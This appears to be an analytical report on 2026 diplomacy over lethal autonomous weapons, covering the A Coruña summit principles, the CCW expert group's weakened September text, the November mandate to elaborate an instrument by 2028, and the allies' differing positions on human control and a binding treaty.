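In February 2026 the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in A Coruña, Spain, gave the allies a broader set of 20 non-binding principles to endorse. According to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed them. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Ukraine did so, but the United States and China did not. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* also lists Russia and Israel among those that refused.

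The principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and call for clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. They encourage governments to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". None of these reported commitments would obviously have forced the Pentagon to change its directive, which already requires testing, training and human judgement.

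At the previous summits, in The Hague and Seoul, around 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more modest text. Only 35 endorsed the new one, so the United States was one of many countries that did not. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even without a legal commitment. Several delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies.

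### What fell out of the UN text in September

The main forum for a treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draw up elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding.

By summer 2026 the group's draft contained detailed measures on human control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) highlights four: a responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon; users would limit its targets, area, duration and number of attacks; only a person could change its targets or mission; and someone would be able to deactivate it.

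The United States and Russia then sought late changes. Le Poidevin of Reuters reported on 4 September that the American position had hardened over six months and that Washington had formally asked at least six countries to back its view of the draft. One diplomat saw this as an attempt to reach consensus. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the American delegate told the meeting that the main remaining problem was how the draft stated the law. He wanted it to separate existing legal duties from other recommendations and to account for states being party to different treaties.

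The group adopted a weaker text that night. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text no longer mentions ethical considerations, design and development, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons. Three of the missing terms (reliability, explainability and traceability) are among the principles that the United States accepted in NATO in 2021. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed terms in the law of war. That is a fair reason to draft carefully, but it also suggests that governments accept words in a voluntary alliance document that they resist in a text that might become a treaty.

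Accounts of the most widely reported cut differ. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, relaying The Washington Post, states that the two delegations got negotiators to drop a requirement that a person verify AI-identified targets before a strike. But the four measures that Human Rights Watch singled out do not include a check of each target. Norway later said that a different requirement had been lost, that a person authorise significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets. France also listed limits on such changes among the missing elements. These may be separate provisions, or the newspaper may have loosely described the one Norway identified.

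A munition that searches farmland for launchers could not have attacked by itself under a rule that a person must verify each target, but it could have under a rule limiting changes, as long as its software did not widen the search or add new types of target.

The text was still an advance because it recognises that complying with the law requires control and human judgement, and that accountability cannot pass to a machine. It also describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is. A United Nations transcript of the final day shows that the chair, like the American directive, counted a particular formation chosen by people as a selected target, but not a whole class of objects. The allies therefore now share much of a definition but disagree about what to do with it.

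Their disagreement became clearer the following week, when diplomats met to prepare the November conference. Most of the positions below come from the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, though those of Turkey and Belgium come partly from the earlier sessions.

| Ally | View of the September text | What it wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Praised the progress on definitions and human control | Several more years of expert work, with voluntary exchanges on national practice |
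| Turkey | Accepted it on the understanding that it created no new duties | No step towards a binding instrument |
| Britain | Called it a significant milestone | A new mandate with broad support |
| Germany | Wanted more in it, but thought it an excellent result given the differences | Deeper work on a "meaningful instrument" |
| France | Welcomed it but listed gaps, such as legal reviews of modified weapons | Possibly negotiations, if others would agree |
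| Norway | Saw clear shortcomings | Negotiations, with a binding instrument as one aim |
| Belgium | Found a draft from the day before adoption far from perfect but acceptable | Negotiations, which it formally proposed in November |

Turkey's position was closer to Washington's than to Norway's, and Britain and Germany did not ask for negotiations as plainly as Norway did, so the division is not simply between America and Europe.

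### The November mandate

Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations (Texas Public Radio, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Belgium was the only NATO member among them.

The proposal failed. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and the final talks ran past 4 a.m. on 21 November. The conference's president told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028.

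An order to "negotiate" would have committed the parties to bargaining over a legal text. The order to "elaborate" lets the experts draft an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could be that of a binding protocol, Anews reports. This keeps a treaty possible without yet committing the governments that oppose one.

News reports give very different figures for how many states want binding rules, mostly because they count different things.

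| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 42 | CCW parties that joined a Brazilian statement in September 2025 declaring themselves ready to move towards negotiations |
| 47 | States that joined a similar Brazilian statement in September 2026 |
| 76 | All states that had expressed support for negotiations by September 2026, including 70 CCW parties |
| Around 100 | States reported in November as favouring a treaty or binding rules |
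| 163 | States that backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee in October 2026 |

The first figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2025). The 47 in the second row understates support because African parties made a separate statement through Algeria. Human Rights Watch's count of 76 combines support expressed on several occasions.

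Press counts of the governments supporting a protocol at the conference were "nearly 100" in The News International, "around 100" in Khaama Press and more than 100 in LB.ua. LB.ua's count seems to include governments that would have accepted a protocol but did not ask for one. If the other two counts do too, that could explain much of the gap between 76 and 100.

The 163 states voted in the General Assembly, and at least 35 of them are outside the CCW, which has only 128 parties. They called for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be binding, and their vote does not commit them to sign the result. The safest measure of firm support within the CCW in September is therefore 70 parties, or 55 per cent.

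The General Assembly's votes also show how the American position has moved. In 2023 its disarmament committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. Turkey abstained, but the United States neither opposed it nor abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In 2024 the Assembly passed a second resolution by 166 votes to 3. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that this resolution did not order treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them. In late 2025 the United States voted with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi against a resolution on military AI that only arranged informal discussions, which passed by 167 votes to 5.

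### Whether existing law is enough

The United States holds that international humanitarian law already governs these weapons. A commander may not launch a munition that cannot distinguish launchers from farm trucks, even if no new treaty mentions AI. In 2025 the UN General Assembly reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with that law. On this view, governments would do more good by explaining how the existing rules apply and comparing how they test and review weapons. Governments can update guidelines as the technology changes, but a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate may regulate weapons that nobody uses any more. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war.

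A new treaty that only repeated the duties of distinction and proportionality would add little, and a badly worded one could lead states outside it to think those duties did not bind them. Michael Horowitz, quoted by CIGI, warns that UN negotiations may become disconnected from what is happening on the ground.

The ICRC replies that the law needs specific limits as well as general duties. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces or armed groups would acquire the weapons.

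The ICRC would allow autonomous attacks on objects only if they are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning, but a weapon searching for that bus would not distinguish the soldiers from the passengers it carries again in the afternoon. Under this limit, a commander could send a munition after purpose-built rocket launchers but not after any covered truck that might hold rockets. Mistakes would still be possible, because software can misidentify a farmer's truck as a launcher. The experts' draft of December 2025 still included the limit, but it had been removed by July, before the final dispute with the United States and Russia.

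Another argument for new rules is that existing law places duties on states and people, not machines, and so may leave accountability gaps (reported by bdnews24, 2026). This is weaker than the ICRC's case because the law already binds whoever launches the weapon, and a treaty would not by itself reveal what that person knew.

The American argument is stronger against a treaty that restates existing law than against the ICRC's proposed limits. Existing law leaves commanders to judge, case by case, whether an autonomous attack on people is acceptable. The ICRC thinks such attacks are so rarely acceptable that a flat ban would be safer. Whether it is right depends on how well the weapons can recognise surrender and injury, and on how far anyone trusts commanders to hold back when the weapons cannot.

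Neither position would give the allies a common rule for the joint strike on the truck. All three could comply with existing law and still require different approvals. Even a binding version of the September text would probably let them keep their own rules, because Italy and Turkey understood human control to include indirect control or limits set beforehand. The CCW's work covers only weapons, so the second ally's labelling software would mostly fall outside it.

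### Which explanations fit the record

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said the governments at A Coruña faced a "prisoner's dilemma". In such a dilemma, each of two rivals does better by racing to arm, whether or not the other holds back. Both therefore race, though both would be better off if neither did.

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines because they fear Russia. But the dilemma applies to limits that would put a country at a disadvantage in battle, and the A Coruña principles would have done so very little. Ukraine, which has more to fear from falling behind Russia than any NATO member, endorsed them. Fear of adversaries better explains why a country would refuse a binding treaty than why it would refuse a voluntary declaration.

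The allies also have different legal obligations. Turkey and the United States are not parties to Additional Protocol I, and Turkey put on record that the September text could not impose that treaty's duties on it. The chair had already reworded several paragraphs to allow for this. Treaty membership explains some of the disputed wording, but not why ethical considerations had to be removed, since a reference to ethics does not depend on which treaties a state has joined. Nor does it explain why Britain and Norway, both parties to the Protocol, asked for different things.

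Governments also guard their right to decide when their own forces may fire. Russia argued that each state should choose its own forms of human control, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports that Washington sought flexibility on human judgement. European allies can also resist common limits. In 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, and Britain and France joined the United States and Russia in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Britain and France may, however, have objected to other parts of the resolution.

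Unlike the others, this explanation accounts for the Europeans' failure to agree among themselves. Belgium, Germany, Norway and a few neighbours could adopt one rule about who must approve a joint strike without American or Russian consent, but they have not publicly done so.

The public record gives less support to dependence on American technology as an explanation. Britain, France and Germany endorsed the A Coruña principles although the United States did not, which would be surprising if dependence determined European policy. Dependence probably matters more when allies try to apply a rule. A government that buys American software may be unable to change a setting or see how the ranking works. ICDS wants Europeans to build their own AI industry partly so that they can use military AI without the United States.

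Secrecy is another obstacle, because a force that publishes its rules of engagement tells the enemy what it will not do. Turkey insisted that nothing in the September text should oblige states to share source code or training data. Allies could still publish a minimum, such as separate approval for each attack on people, and keep the details classified. They may have agreed to more than this in NATO's secret rules of engagement, in which case their differences are smaller than they appear from public documents.

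Delegates at A Coruña blamed distrust between Washington and Europe, which helps to explain the timing. When the United States endorsed the previous summit's text, Russia was already at war in Ukraine and China was already a rival. Since then, the administration and its relations with Europe had changed. But distrust cannot be the origin of the disagreement, because the Pentagon chose "appropriate levels of human judgment" in 2012, and Germany and France had declared their opposition to fully autonomous weapons by 2019. Countries also align differently depending on the issue. In 2025 Ukraine sided with China, Russia and the United States in wanting to keep the word "lethal" in the definition, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

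The consensus rule best explains the November result. With 70 of 128 parties in favour, a simple majority vote would have started negotiations. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft, opens with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". In the last week, this rule allowed a few delegations to reopen paragraphs that others had thought nearly finished. The consensus rule does not explain the outcome at A Coruña, where any country could sign without waiting for the rest.

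Supporters of a treaty could get around the consensus rule. Panama has raised the possibility of using Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of parties call a conference to consider a new protocol, although that conference might also seek consensus. Supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. Singapore objects that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that build these weapons, and Britain and South Korea want to keep the talks in a forum that includes the major powers.

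Allies are already split over the cluster munitions treaty, which Britain, France and Germany joined and the United States did not. Its members may fight alongside countries that use cluster munitions, but they may not use the weapons themselves, or expressly request their use when the choice of munitions is theirs alone. A similar split over a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave coalition planners with different rules for the drone, the software and the munition, but each ally would at least know what the others had promised.
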